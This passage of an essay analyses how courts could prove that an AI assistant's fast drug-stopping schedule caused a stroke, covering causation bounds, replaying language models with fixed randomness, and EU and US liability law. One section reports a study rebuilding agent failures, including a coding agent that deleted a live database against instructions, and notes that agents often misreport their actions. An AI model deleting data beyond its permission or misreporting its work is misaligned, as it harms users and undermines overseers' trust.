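The message would have to be strong evidence that the claimant had not decided. For the lower limit to reach 50%, the court must be at least 71% sure of this, since 71% of 70% is 50%. Without the message, the court is 24% sure. To raise that to 71%, the message must be eight times as likely to come from an undecided patient as from a decided one. Suppose 60% of undecided patients and 10% of decided patients express doubt in their first message. Doubt is then six times as likely from an undecided patient, and it raises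 the lower limit from 17% to 46%, which is not enough. If only 5% of decided patients expressed doubt, the lower limit would rise to 55%. Someone would have to measure these frequencies, perhaps by asking new users about their plans before they type anything.

After the assistant's first reply, the log partly reflects the assistant's influence. Suppose the patient asks whether the tablets are still necessary, and the assistant answers that many people stop safely. The patient writes "OK, I'm stopping on Monday" and then receives the schedule. The assistant helped to bring about that decision, but someone who treats the message as background would count the patient among those who had already decided and conclude that the schedule made no difference.

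Whether this helps the claimant depends on which outputs the suit covers. If it covers only the schedule, the comparison leaves the earlier reply in place and the claimant probably loses. If the earlier reply was also careless and the suit covers both, the comparison removes both and the claimant may win. The company could correctly object that the 300 strokes are evidence about the schedule, not about conversations of this kind.

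Users also word their messages to get an answer, so someone who expects a refusal may say that a doctor has approved the plan. An assistant may begin a reply with "since you've decided to stop", and a patient who was still hesitating may not bother to correct it. The safest evidence is what the patient wrote before any reply, but that may be only four or five words, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have influenced even those.

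A patient's firm decision to stop doesn't defeat every claim, either. It shows that the patient would have stopped without the schedule, but in a negligence case a court may compare what happened with what would have happened on a slower schedule, which a patient determined to stop might well have followed.

### Groups within groups

Patients differ in more than whether they had already decided to stop. Suppose the claimant had not decided to stop, had previously had a stroke, and had never missed a tablet. The claimant would then belong to all four groups in the table below. The figures in the table are consistent with the earlier ones.

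| Group | Recipients | Risk without the schedule | Risk with it | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received it | 10,000 | 2.5% | 3% | 17% |
| Had not decided to stop | 4,286 | 0.5% | 1.67% | 70% |
| Also had an earlier stroke | 429 | 2% | 3% | 33% |
| Also never missed a tablet | 214 | 1% | 3% | 67% |

Each added fact moves the lower limit across 50%. This is the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates don't show which group to use. Corradi and Musio note that the choice can significantly change the conclusion.

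The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible, but narrower groups contain fewer people, which makes their statistics less reliable. The last row contains about six strokes, so its 67% would be little better than a guess. Dawid and Musio describe one of the Lipitor claimants, Juanita, by her age, weight, body mass index and four blood measurements. Few people in any study would match her on all seven.

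One can at least leave out traits that have nothing to do with the injury. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a drug case from the 1990s, prosecutors had to show how much heroin a man had smuggled on trips when he wasn't caught. They used the amounts found on other Nigerian couriers arrested at the same New York airport. Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson pointed out in 2001 that he also belonged to other groups, including toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge. Data on toll collectors clearly wouldn't help estimate how much heroin he carried, but it is less obvious why nationality and airport were the right traits to use. In the stroke example, all the traits plausibly affect the risk, so one can't choose between the rows by relevance alone.

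The problem is less severe if the number expresses the court's uncertainty. Dawid and colleagues distinguish a rate in a group of similar people from a degree of belief about one person. On the second reading, 17% and 70% are reasonable conclusions from different amounts of information, not conflicting facts about the claimant, and a court should use all the information it has. In practice the parties decide what information that is, so the result may depend on which side can afford another study. The claimant would bring up the indecision and the perfect record with the tablets, and the company would bring up the earlier stroke.

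### Is a number enough?

Suppose the three conditions hold, the lower limit is 67%, and there is no chat log. Some lawyers and philosophers would still not let the claimant win on that number alone.

Doubts about applying a group figure to one person usually start from two imaginary cases. The blue bus case grew out of *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, decided in Massachusetts in 1945, in which a driver said a bus had forced her off the road at night. She lost, although the defendant held the only franchise for a bus line on that street. In the classroom version, one company runs 80% of the town's buses, its buses are all blue, and no one saw the colour of the bus involved. In the gatecrasher case, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with no evidence except the 50.1% chance that a spectator didn't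 pay. If that were enough, they could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that such figures lack the right causal connection with the disputed fact. The bus being blue causes a witness to say it was blue, but the company's share of the traffic has nothing to do with which bus was there that night. By this test, the stroke rates are not individual evidence, since they would be practically the same whether or not the schedule caused this claimant's stroke. A message expressing doubt comes closer to meeting the test, because the claimant's indecision produced it. But the message only shows which group the claimant belongs to. The 70% within that group is still a statistic, so a court that applied Thomson's test strictly would have trouble with almost any claim about a common disease.

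In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained the difference in terms of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it if it were false. The organisers' figures would have been the same if the spectator had paid, so a verdict based on them is not sensitive. Enoch and colleagues are mainly concerned with incentives, and do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. If spectators can lose a lawsuit because of how many other people sneaked in, buying a ticket doesn't protect them.

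That objection is weaker in a case against an AI company, because the rates describe the effects of its own product. If it gives safer answers, the rates should improve and it should lose fewer cases. But this works only if the figures are adjusted for confounding. If the company replaced the schedule with an answer that had no effect on anyone, the 10,000 in the hidden-trait example would still have 250 strokes, a rate of 2.5% against 1% for other patients. A court that used the raw ratio would calculate a lower limit of 60% and hold the company liable for all 250. The company could then avoid liability only by turning away people who had decided to stop, which is a poor incentive.

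Defenders of probabilistic proof reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argued in 2003 that we trust an eyewitness because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right, which is also a fact about a group. Refusing to use good statistics also causes mistakes. If the lower limit is 67%, a company that pays all 300 patients wrongly pays at most 100 of them, while paying nobody wrongly leaves at least 200 injured people with nothing.

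David Kaye offered a different defence in 1979. A claimant who brings only a statistic, when better evidence should be available, gives the court reason to suspect that the better evidence is unfavourable. On this view, a statistic can be enough in principle, but it should not help a stroke claimant who has deleted the chat log.

Many American courts accept a doubled risk as proof, but others have refused to rely on statistics alone. Schachtman Law's *Risk and Causation in the Law* lists several such rulings. In *Johnston v. United States* (1984), a federal court in Kansas said that an expert who attributes one person's disease to an exposure is still speculating, even when the statistical probability is above 50%. In *Norman v. National Gypsum* (1990), a federal court in Tennessee wanted evidence of asbestos fibres in the claimant's lungs as well as figures on asbestos, smoking and cancer.

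A lower limit above one half should probably be enough if the three conditions hold and the claimant has produced whatever individual evidence exists. In one respect it is better than the bus company's 80%, because it is a minimum. But few claimants will meet those requirements, and a limit computed from raw records should not count. When the range includes one half, there is no good reason to use the midpoint. *The Probability of Causation* ends with sympathy for a judge who learns only that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8. A claimant with no other evidence should lose that case, because no evidence shows that the probability is 0.6 rather than 0.45.

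### If the stroke was partly luck

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about what would have happened to the claimant without the schedule, even if nobody can discover it. If strokes are partly random, there may be no such fact.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) describes a model of this kind that James Robins and Sander Greenland published in 2000. In the model, each person has one probability of injury with the exposure and another without it. Chance determines the outcome under the condition that occurs, and the outcome under the other condition is undefined. A patient who received the schedule would then have a probability of injury without it, but a court could not find Y0, the patient's outcome without the schedule, because it would be undefined.

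In *Russian roulette* (2024), Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil give the example of a person who spins the cylinder and fires a gun with either six or seven chambers, one of them loaded. Nothing about the person predicts where the cylinder stops. Suppose someone replaces the seven-chamber gun with the six-chamber one, and the player dies. The switch raised the risk of death from 1/7 to 1/6, so the lower limit on the probability of necessity is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. If the seven-chamber gun's spin would have been independent of the one that killed the player, the player would have survived with probability 6/7, or 86%. Both calculations use the same two risks, but they differ in what they assume about the seven-chamber gun's spin, which never took place.

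Dawid's alternative to deterministic models makes that assumption explicit. Dawid and Musio explain that the analyst chooses which background facts to keep the same in the real and imagined worlds, and chance then operates separately in each. The answer depends heavily on this choice. For example, suppose a patient who had decided to stop had a 4% risk of stroke with or without the schedule. If the analyst keeps only the decision fixed, the patient would have had a 96% chance of escaping the stroke. But if three quarters of such strokes come from a clot that was already there and bound to cause one, and the analyst also keeps the clot fixed, that chance drops to about 25%.

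Dawid and Musio call this choice "a matter of imagination rather than science". Courts sometimes make it on policy grounds. When American states sued tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, the companies could argue that with better warnings people would have lived longer and so cost the states more. According to Dawid and colleagues, courts usually refused to hear this defence, and compared the real world with one in which people lived just as long but were healthier.

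Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, would keep unobserved outcomes out of treatment decisions altogether. A court can't do that, because the but-for test depends on one. Dawid accepts this with some irritation, saying in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) that questions about the causes of effects involve "too many ambiguities" and that he hasn't managed to avoid counterfactuals.

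Pearl replies that what looks like chance is ignorance of detail. In a passage that Beckers quotes, Tian and Pearl attribute the randomness in data to missing facts about each person, including physiology, history, state of mind, and the time and manner of exposure. For the stroke claimant, these might include the state of one artery and the hour of the last tablet. On this view, a court that knew all these facts would know whether the stroke would have happened anyway, so the but-for question always has an answer and the bounds only reflect what the court doesn't know. Pearl also argues that counterfactuals can't be defined without this assumption.

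Beckers disagrees with both. Determinism is unproven, and even in a deterministic world a coarse description can leave outcomes to chance, as when a model of a pool table includes only the fact that two balls collided. But Beckers argues that counterfactuals can still have definite probabilities, as long as the model includes every real cause. An event stays as it was if its direct causes are all the same in the imagined world, and is left to chance again if they differ.

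That rule gives a sensible answer for the patient who had decided to stop. In a model with only the schedule and the stroke, the schedule is a direct cause, so removing it means drawing the outcome again, with a 96% chance of avoiding the stroke. If the model also includes the tablets, the patient stops them on the same day with or without the schedule. The direct causes of the stroke haven't changed, so the stroke still happens and the probability of necessity is zero. For a patient who would have kept taking the medicine, the direct causes do change, so the rule gives only a probability that the patient would have avoided the stroke.

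The claimant's lower limit doesn't depend on who is right about chance, because Dawid and Musio show that both kinds of model can be written in terms of Y1 and Y0 and so give the same bounds. An exact probability would require a complete list of causes, which no one has for a stroke. Beckers thinks such a list is most realistic for systems that people have built, including computer programs.

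## Can re-running the AI system show what would have happened?

The claimant says that a defect in the assistant produced the schedule and that the schedule caused the stroke. With the right records, testers can check the first link by restoring the assistant to its state before it produced the schedule and running it again. They can't test the second link this way, because it depends on what a person did and nobody can return the patient to the day before the schedule arrived.

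Suppose the alleged defect is a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its assistant) telling the assistant to answer directly and not to refer people to their doctors. Testers submit the claimant's message many times with the line and many times without it, and count how often the harmful schedule appears in each set. The answers vary because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a weighted list. No patient sees the answers, and because the testers choose which runs include the line, the comparison avoids the kind of confounding that affects the stroke records.

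### Adding up the two links

Suppose the schedule appears in 90% of runs with the line and 5% without it. By the risk-ratio formula, the probability of necessity for the first link is at least 1 − 5/90, or 94%. With 100 runs of each kind, sampling error might reduce that lower bound to about 86%, but testers can easily do thousands of runs to shrink the error.

The defect caused the stroke, in the but-for sense, if the patient would not have received the schedule without the line and would not have had the stroke without the schedule. For a patient who had not decided to stop the medicine, the lower limit on the second link was 70%. The first link can therefore fail at most 6% of the time and the second at most 30%. Even if those failures never coincide, both links hold at least 64% of the time:

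probability that both links hold ≥ 94% + 70% − 100% = 64%

If the links are independent, one can multiply the two limits instead, which gives 66%.

| Claimant | First link | Second link | Whole chain | Whole chain if the links are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not decided to stop | 94% | 70% | 64% | 66% |
| Unknown | 94% | 17% | 11% | 16% |

These are all minimums. For the whole chain to be more than 50% likely, the claimant needs to show that the second link is at least 56% likely, or 53% if the links are independent.

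Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2024), in *Mediated probabilities of causation*, study chains like this one, in which a court knows that the middle event happened. They use a version of the independence assumption in their formulas, but call it strong and point out that even a randomised experiment can't enforce it. It is easier to accept here, since the assistant's random choices have nothing to do with the patient's arteries once the message is fixed. The sum can also be done without the assumption, which lowers this claimant's figure by only two percentage points.

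Both calculations assume that the defect acts only through the schedule. That would be false if the same line had also made the assistant more casual about strokes in a chat the week before. Removing the line would then change what the patient believed as well as what they received.

The chat log is valuable here because it proves that the middle event happened. Suppose the schedule appeared in only 9% of chats with the line and 0.5% of chats without it. The first link is still 94%. But a study that compared undecided patients using the two versions of the assistant would find stroke rates of about 0.61% and 0.51%. Those rates give a lower limit of only 16%, because most users of either version never saw the schedule. Dawid and colleagues showed that such data can't raise the lower limit, but their result doesn't apply to a claimant with a log, who keeps the 64%.

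Runs without the line also show what the assistant would have written instead. Suppose they produce a slower schedule 60% of the time, the same schedule with a warning 25%, a refusal 10% and the original schedule 5%. In the earlier comparison of alternative answers, the probability of necessity was 65%, 45% and 20% for the first three. For the original schedule it is zero. The average, weighted by how often each answer appears, is 52%. A court would no longer have to guess how likely each answer was, though it would still have to decide which ones were careful.

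### Rebuilding reported failures

The largest test of this kind concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as deleting files or sending payments. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a framework for testing news reports of agents' failures as causal claims.

In one of their cases, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, the cause was a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. Wang and colleagues built two offline copies of this setup. In one, the software tests use the live database, and in the other, the control, they use a temporary one. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the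 shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. A program checked whether the records had survived, because agents often misreport what they have done.

Wang and colleagues made 108 such rebuilds from 253 reports and ran five current models on them, usually three times in each condition. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the blamed cause and in at most 1% of sessions without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 64 of 357 sessions with the cause and 1 of 549 without it. So within the rebuilds, at least 99% of that model's harmful sessions would have been harmless without the blamed cause.

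Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the harm in 89% of the rebuilds, but that figure includes results from older and weaker models and from rebuilds they adjusted after a first failure. In the main runs, 51 of the 108 rebuilds produced no harm with any of the five models.

They also looked for the cause of each harmful session. They cut 208 sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times unchanged and five times with each of several single edits, such as removing the request for the harmful step or adding a warning about the danger. An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm, the drop was larger than chance would easily explain, and a neutral note of the same length did not halve the harm. At least one edit met this test in 118 sessions. The most common causes were that the task included a request for the step (63 sessions)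 and that the model had never seen the danger (53). In 42 sessions the model had seen the danger, and even a warning right before the step did not halve the harm.

With just five tries, an edit can pass the statistical rule that Wang and colleagues used only if it reduces the number of harmful choices from five to none. Even that result is compatible with true rates of 57% before the edit and 43% after, which would put the probability of necessity for that session as low as about a quarter. The rule is so strict that it has probably also missed real causes among the other 90 sessions.

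In 62 sessions, more than one edit passed, so each of those sessions had more than one necessary cause. Showing that the user's request was one of them would therefore not excuse a missing warning.

These counts measure the probability that a type of act will cause a type of harm, which Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, calls forward-looking causation. They don't prove what happened in the original incidents, and they come from current models, which are mostly not the ones in the news reports. The results also depend on details that the reports leave out. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions, the two versions agreed on only six about whether the blamed cause produced the harm. The edits to single steps come closer to what a court wants, because they start from everything in the model's context in one session. A company with complete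 logs could apply the same method to the real event.

### Comparing a run with its repeats

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. If they are right, an expert can't identify the step that caused the failure just by reading the log, though lawyers might prefer that method. On one benchmark, the best AI judges given this task find the responsible step about 14% of the time, according to Shah (2026) in *Causal Agent Replay*. Shah's method instead changes a step and runs the agent forward from there.

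Running forward can also mislead, because any randomness after the changed step is drawn again. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with an invented four-step program. The first step has no effect on the score. The second is a lookup that returns 0 or 1 at random, and half of the final score comes directly from it. The other half comes from the last step, which copies the lookup 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. If testers start with a run that scored 1, change the first step and run the rest again, the average score falls to 0.5 because the lookup is random again. Changing the lookup itself also gives 0.5, so the two steps look equally important.

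*ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids this with a placebo. Testers restore the agent to the moment before a step, replay its original action, and let it continue with new randomness. They then compare a changed action with that placebo rather than the original run. With this comparison, the irrelevant step in Mahale's program would correctly show no effect.

Mahale's own solution is to reuse the original run's random numbers for the later steps. The irrelevant step then has an effect of exactly zero. But the lookup also has zero effect in about one run in ten, when the last step reverses it and the two halves of its effect cancel. So a zero in one replay doesn't prove that a step did nothing.

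Changing one thing at a time also fails when there are backup causes, as the but-for test does. *AUDITA* (2026) first discards candidate causes whose effect never reached the outcome, then tests the rest by replay. For the types of incident it covers, its results match those of Wright's NESS test, which can handle backup causes.

### Keeping the same random numbers

A court wants to know what text this user would have received on this occasion, and reusing the random numbers behind the output seems to show that. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) explain how to do this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. For each token, the model gives every option a probability. Using the Gumbel-max method, their software adds a random number to the logarithm of each probability and picks the option with the highest total. To see what would have happened with a different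 prompt, they recompute the probabilities, keep the same random numbers and pick again.

Chatzi and colleagues took a sad story that a model had written about a Captain Lyra, changed the name to Maeve, and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The new story matched the old one for a few sentences, then diverged and ended happily. The name made the difference on that run, although nobody would say that the name Lyra makes stories sad. Deleting a harmless line from a system prompt could likewise make a dangerous schedule disappear by chance, so one such replay is poor evidence of a defect. Testers should also delete lines that nobody blames, to see whether the schedule disappears then too.

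The method also works for changes to the model itself, which matter when the alleged defect lies in its training. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) runs different models on the same random numbers and needs up to 75% fewer samples to compare them. If nobody saved the random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers from the text what they might have been. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so this gives a range of alternative texts.

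A harder problem is that the result depends on how the software turns random numbers into words. Suppose the schedule appears in half of all runs, with or without the disputed line, and each run draws a random number between 0 and 1. One program writes the schedule whenever the number is below 0.5. Another writes it when the number is below 0.5 with the line, or above 0.5 without it. Nobody could tell the two programs apart by counting outputs. But if the number in the claimant's run was 0.3, the first program would still have written the schedule without the line, and the second would not have.

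Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, makes the same point with a similar example and recommends running the model again on the changed prompt. This gives a fresh draw, as in Watson and Beckers's model of strokes. The table compares three assumptions for a case where the AI system either writes the schedule or doesn't.

| Assumption about the randomness | Schedule in 90% of runs with the defect, 5% without | Schedule in 30% with, 20% without |
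|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, same random numbers | 94% | 33% |
| New draw, as Beckers recommends | 95% | 80% |
| As little overlap as possible | 100% | 100% |

The choice of method hardly matters when a defect has a large effect, but it can decide the case when the effect is small. An expert who then reports 80% without mentioning the choice leaves out the main assumption. The Gumbel-max method favours the original text, so with two options it gives the lowest figure that the rates allow, which makes it the safest basis for a verdict against the company.

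Real answers contain hundreds of tokens, and the same words can mean different things in different situations. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have meant facing the lion. A method that favours the token "2" would turn a cautious agent into a reckless one, so Pona and colleagues compare what the actions mean. In the stroke case, testers would have to define "too fast" before they start counting schedules, because a differently worded schedule at the same speed is just as dangerous.

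### What someone has to keep

Anyone who wants to repeat the claimant's chat needs records that the company usually holds, and may need a court order to get them.

| Record | Why testers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, in a form that still runs | Its successor may answer differently |
| The system prompt and any safety filters | The alleged defect may be there |
| The full conversation, stored memories, and any files or search results the assistant used | The model's answer depends on all of them |
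| Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choices are | They affect how often the schedule appears |
| Random numbers, hardware and software versions | Exact replay depends on them |

Wang and colleagues found that public reports rarely give the model version, the system prompt or the earlier conversation. Of their 51 rebuilds that failed at first, 11 needed a product detail that the report had left out.

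Exact replay can easily fail even with good records. Mahale cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 tries, even though its temperature was set to zero, which should remove the randomness. The answers varied because the load on the server affected the calculations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of an agent's environment at 24 points and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points, and at 20 points when the simulated tools failed more often. They differed because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once that was restored too, every copy matched the original run.

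They also warn that exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's own servers. The claimant doesn't need exact replay, because the 94% depends only on the two rates. Testers still need to confirm they have the right set-up. If the schedule never appears in 1,000 runs with the line in place, something is probably missing from the records.

### The patient's side of the conversation

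In the Replit case, the harm happened inside a computer, so the rebuild could test the whole chain of events. In a stroke case, the chain includes a person reading an answer and acting on it, which re-running the AI system can't reproduce.

Testers can re-run only the assistant's side of the conversation. If they remove the defective line from the start, the assistant's first reply may change, and the claimant's next message in the log would then respond to something the assistant didn't write in the re-run. Testers could have a second model play the claimant, but its messages wouldn't show whether the real claimant would have followed a slower schedule, phoned the doctor after a warning, or found the same bad advice on a forum after a refusal.

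Evidence about that has to come from the claimant's own history and from studies of people who asked similar questions. Even if a perfect replay raised the probability of the first link to 100%, a claimant with a 17% probability on the second would still have only 17% for the whole chain.

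## What do legal systems do when individual causation cannot be shown?

In the hidden-trait version of the stroke case, the probability that the schedule made the difference lies between 17% and 100%. A court has to decide the case even though that range includes 50%. Some legal rules leave the loss with the claimant, some move it to the defendant, and others divide it.

Suppose each stroke costs the patient $100,000 and all 300 patients sue. The table shows the total the company would pay at different baseline risks for the exposed group.

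| Rule | q = 2.5% (lower limit 17%) | q = 1% (lower limit 67%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | $0 | $30 million |
| Presumption that the company can't rebut | $30 million | $30 million |
| Proportional liability at the lower limit | $5 million | $20 million |
| Loss of chance, by subtracting risks | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Test used for American nuclear workers | $0 or $30 million, depending on how uncertain q is | $30 million |
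| *Cost of the strokes the schedule caused* | *$5–30 million* | *$20–30 million* |

### Leaving the loss with the claimant

Under the ordinary burden of proof, a claimant loses if the evidence shows only that the probability of causation is between 17% and 100%. This rule protects companies from paying for injuries they may not have caused, and it saves money because judges can dismiss weak claims before trial. It is a reasonable way to handle doubt about a single unusual accident.

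It works less well when an assistant gives thousands of people the same answer. If all 300 claimants lose on the same statistics, the company pays nothing, so liability gives it no reason to replace the schedule. The company is best placed to follow up the patients who ask, but it also has a reason not to measure q, because the lower limit is zero while q is unknown and a measurement could only raise that limit.

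### Making the defendant disprove causation

A presumption changes who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that it wasn't his. Neither could, so both were liable. Both possible causes in that case were careless defendants, whereas in the stroke case the other possible cause is usually the patient's own decision to stop.

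The European Union has adopted much broader presumptions in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but five situations make this easier:

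| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with the defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

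To get disclosure, a claimant needs only enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court then orders the company to hand over what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. For the stroke claimant, this could include the system prompt and the other logs needed to re-run the assistant. It could also include other patients' chats, which might show how many of them had already decided to stop. Disclosure wouldn't produce q, because a company can disclose only evidence it has. The company can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as pharmacy records.

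Whether the presumption of a causal link covers the stroke depends on what "typically" means. On one reading, damage qualifies if it is consistent with the defect, as the stroke seems to be, since strokes are a well-known result of stopping a blood thinner too fast. But the recitals, the explanatory notes that the Council of the EU published with the text, describe damage that the defect typically causes, judging mainly by similar cases. If "similar cases" means strokes among people who received such a schedule, a court would need to know how many of those strokes the schedule caused, which is the original problem. The first reading fits the article better and would help the claimant far more.

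The recitals explain that national courts often demand a high degree of probability, and that where proof is excessively difficult, the claimant should instead have to show only that the defect is a "likely" cause. One example is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. If "likely" means more than 50%, this helps claimants in countries with a stricter standard, but adds little in countries that already require only that causation be more probable than not. A claimant whose statistics put the probability of causation anywhere from 17% to 100% would still fail on those statistics alone. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review of national laws, reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test of difficulty. More people could then use the presumption, but they would still have to show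 that causation was likely.

French judges could infer causation from "serious, specific and consistent" evidence even when medical research had not established a link. In *N.W. v Sanofi Pasteur*, a man had developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, and such evidence could include the timing and the absence of any family history. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the EU accepted this approach, but ruled that courts could not automatically find causation from a fixed list of facts.

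A defendant may rebut any of the directive's presumptions. If the company has to show that the stroke would probably have happened anyway, it must bring the upper limit on the probability of causation below 50%. For an injury this rare, population figures leave that limit at 100%, so the company would need evidence about the claimant, such as a message showing that she or he had already thrown the tablets away.

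The recitals justify making proof easier for claimants on the ground that manufacturers know more about their products than injured people do. That is a good reason to help claimants prove what went wrong inside the assistant, but a weaker reason to presume that the schedule changed what the patient did, because the patient knows more about that than the company does.

Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, argued during negotiations on the text that a product's complexity alone should not ease the claimant's burden of proof, because AI producers would then bear it in nearly every case. It also predicted more lawsuits and higher costs. The final text partly answers the first objection by also requiring the claimant to show that a defect or causal link is likely. An assessment of the German draft published by Mondaq, a legal publisher, similarly says that the burden formally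 stays with the claimant, but in practice the defendant may often have to disprove the claim. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that wider liability without fault will deter developers, who can't control how others use their software. In the stroke example, the company would pay for 300 strokes when it may have caused only 50. It might stop answering questions about medicines, which would be worse for patients who would then stop their medicine overnight.

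### Does the directive cover a schedule?

The presumptions apply only if the assistant counts as a product. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) interprets the directive as covering software that a company provides as a tool, but not a service that a company delivers using software. It concludes that a defective companion chatbot for consumers would clearly be a product, but expects that the Court of Justice will have to decide how to distinguish the two.

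Written advice is a difficult case. In 2021, the same court ruled under the old directive on a health tip in an Austrian newspaper, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have been minutes. A reader who followed it was injured, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The assistant's maker could argue that a bad schedule is also wrong information. The claimant could answer that a newspaper prints what someone wrote, while the assistant generates the schedule, so a dangerous schedule shows that the software is working badly. The claimant has the better argument, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

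The patient's own choice also complicates causation. The European Law Institute points out that when software prompts a person to do something harmful, national law decides whether the software legally caused the harm. National law also sets the standard of proof and the rules for cases with several possible causes, and these differ considerably between countries. The directive prevents a third party's conduct from reducing the company's liability, so bad advice from a friend wouldn't reduce the award, but the claimant's own carelessness could.

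### Dates and national laws

The EU directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the starting point by a day, but the EU has not delayed the directive. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so an assistant launched in October 2026 would normally fall outside the new directive, although the recitals treat a substantially modified product as essentially new. Lawyers will probably argue over which updates are substantial when software changes every few weeks.

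National parliaments also have to turn the directive into law by 9 December. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage, and five with no known progress. Germany has since adopted its law, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it will apply from 9 December. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A claimant generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so where a country is late, its courts can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

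Another delay affects the presumption for broken safety rules. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed duties for one large class of high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, claimants can't use a breach of those duties to have a defect presumed. Under the recitals, a product's lack of legally required logging counts as one such breach, so a logging duty would help people who need the records for a replay.

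### The directive that the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. If a company had broken a duty of care, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, a court would presume that the carelessness caused the output. The claimant would still have to prove that the output caused the damage. The presumption would have helped the stroke claimant link the faulty system prompt to the schedule, which testers can already put at 94%, but not link the schedule to the stroke, where the lower limit is 17%.

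The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, connects the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal, including how to assign responsibility among the companies behind one AI system. The AI Act sets out what companies must do, but it doesn't determine whether a particular person's injury would have happened anyway.

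### American bills

California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present other evidence about causation, so the company could argue that the patient would have stopped the medicine anyway. The law therefore leaves the range at 17–100%.

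The American Law Institute has had a project on civil liability for AI since 2024. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI companies. The European Law Institute also lists a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which circulated in March 2026, and considers neither certain to become law. Treating an assistant as a product would let the patient use product liability law, but it wouldn't show that a defect caused the stroke.

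### Paying in proportion

Proportional liability replaces a yes-or-no verdict with a share of the damages equal to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. At 17%, each claimant receives about $16,700, and at 67% about $66,700. The *Principles of European Tort Law*, a model code that a group of scholars published in 2005, takes this approach by making victims bear a share of their loss equal to the likelihood that something on their own side caused it.

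The main advantage is deterrence. If every claimant is paid at the lower limit, the company's total bill equals the cost of the strokes that the schedule added on balance:

300 × (1 − q/3%) = 10,000 × (3% − q)

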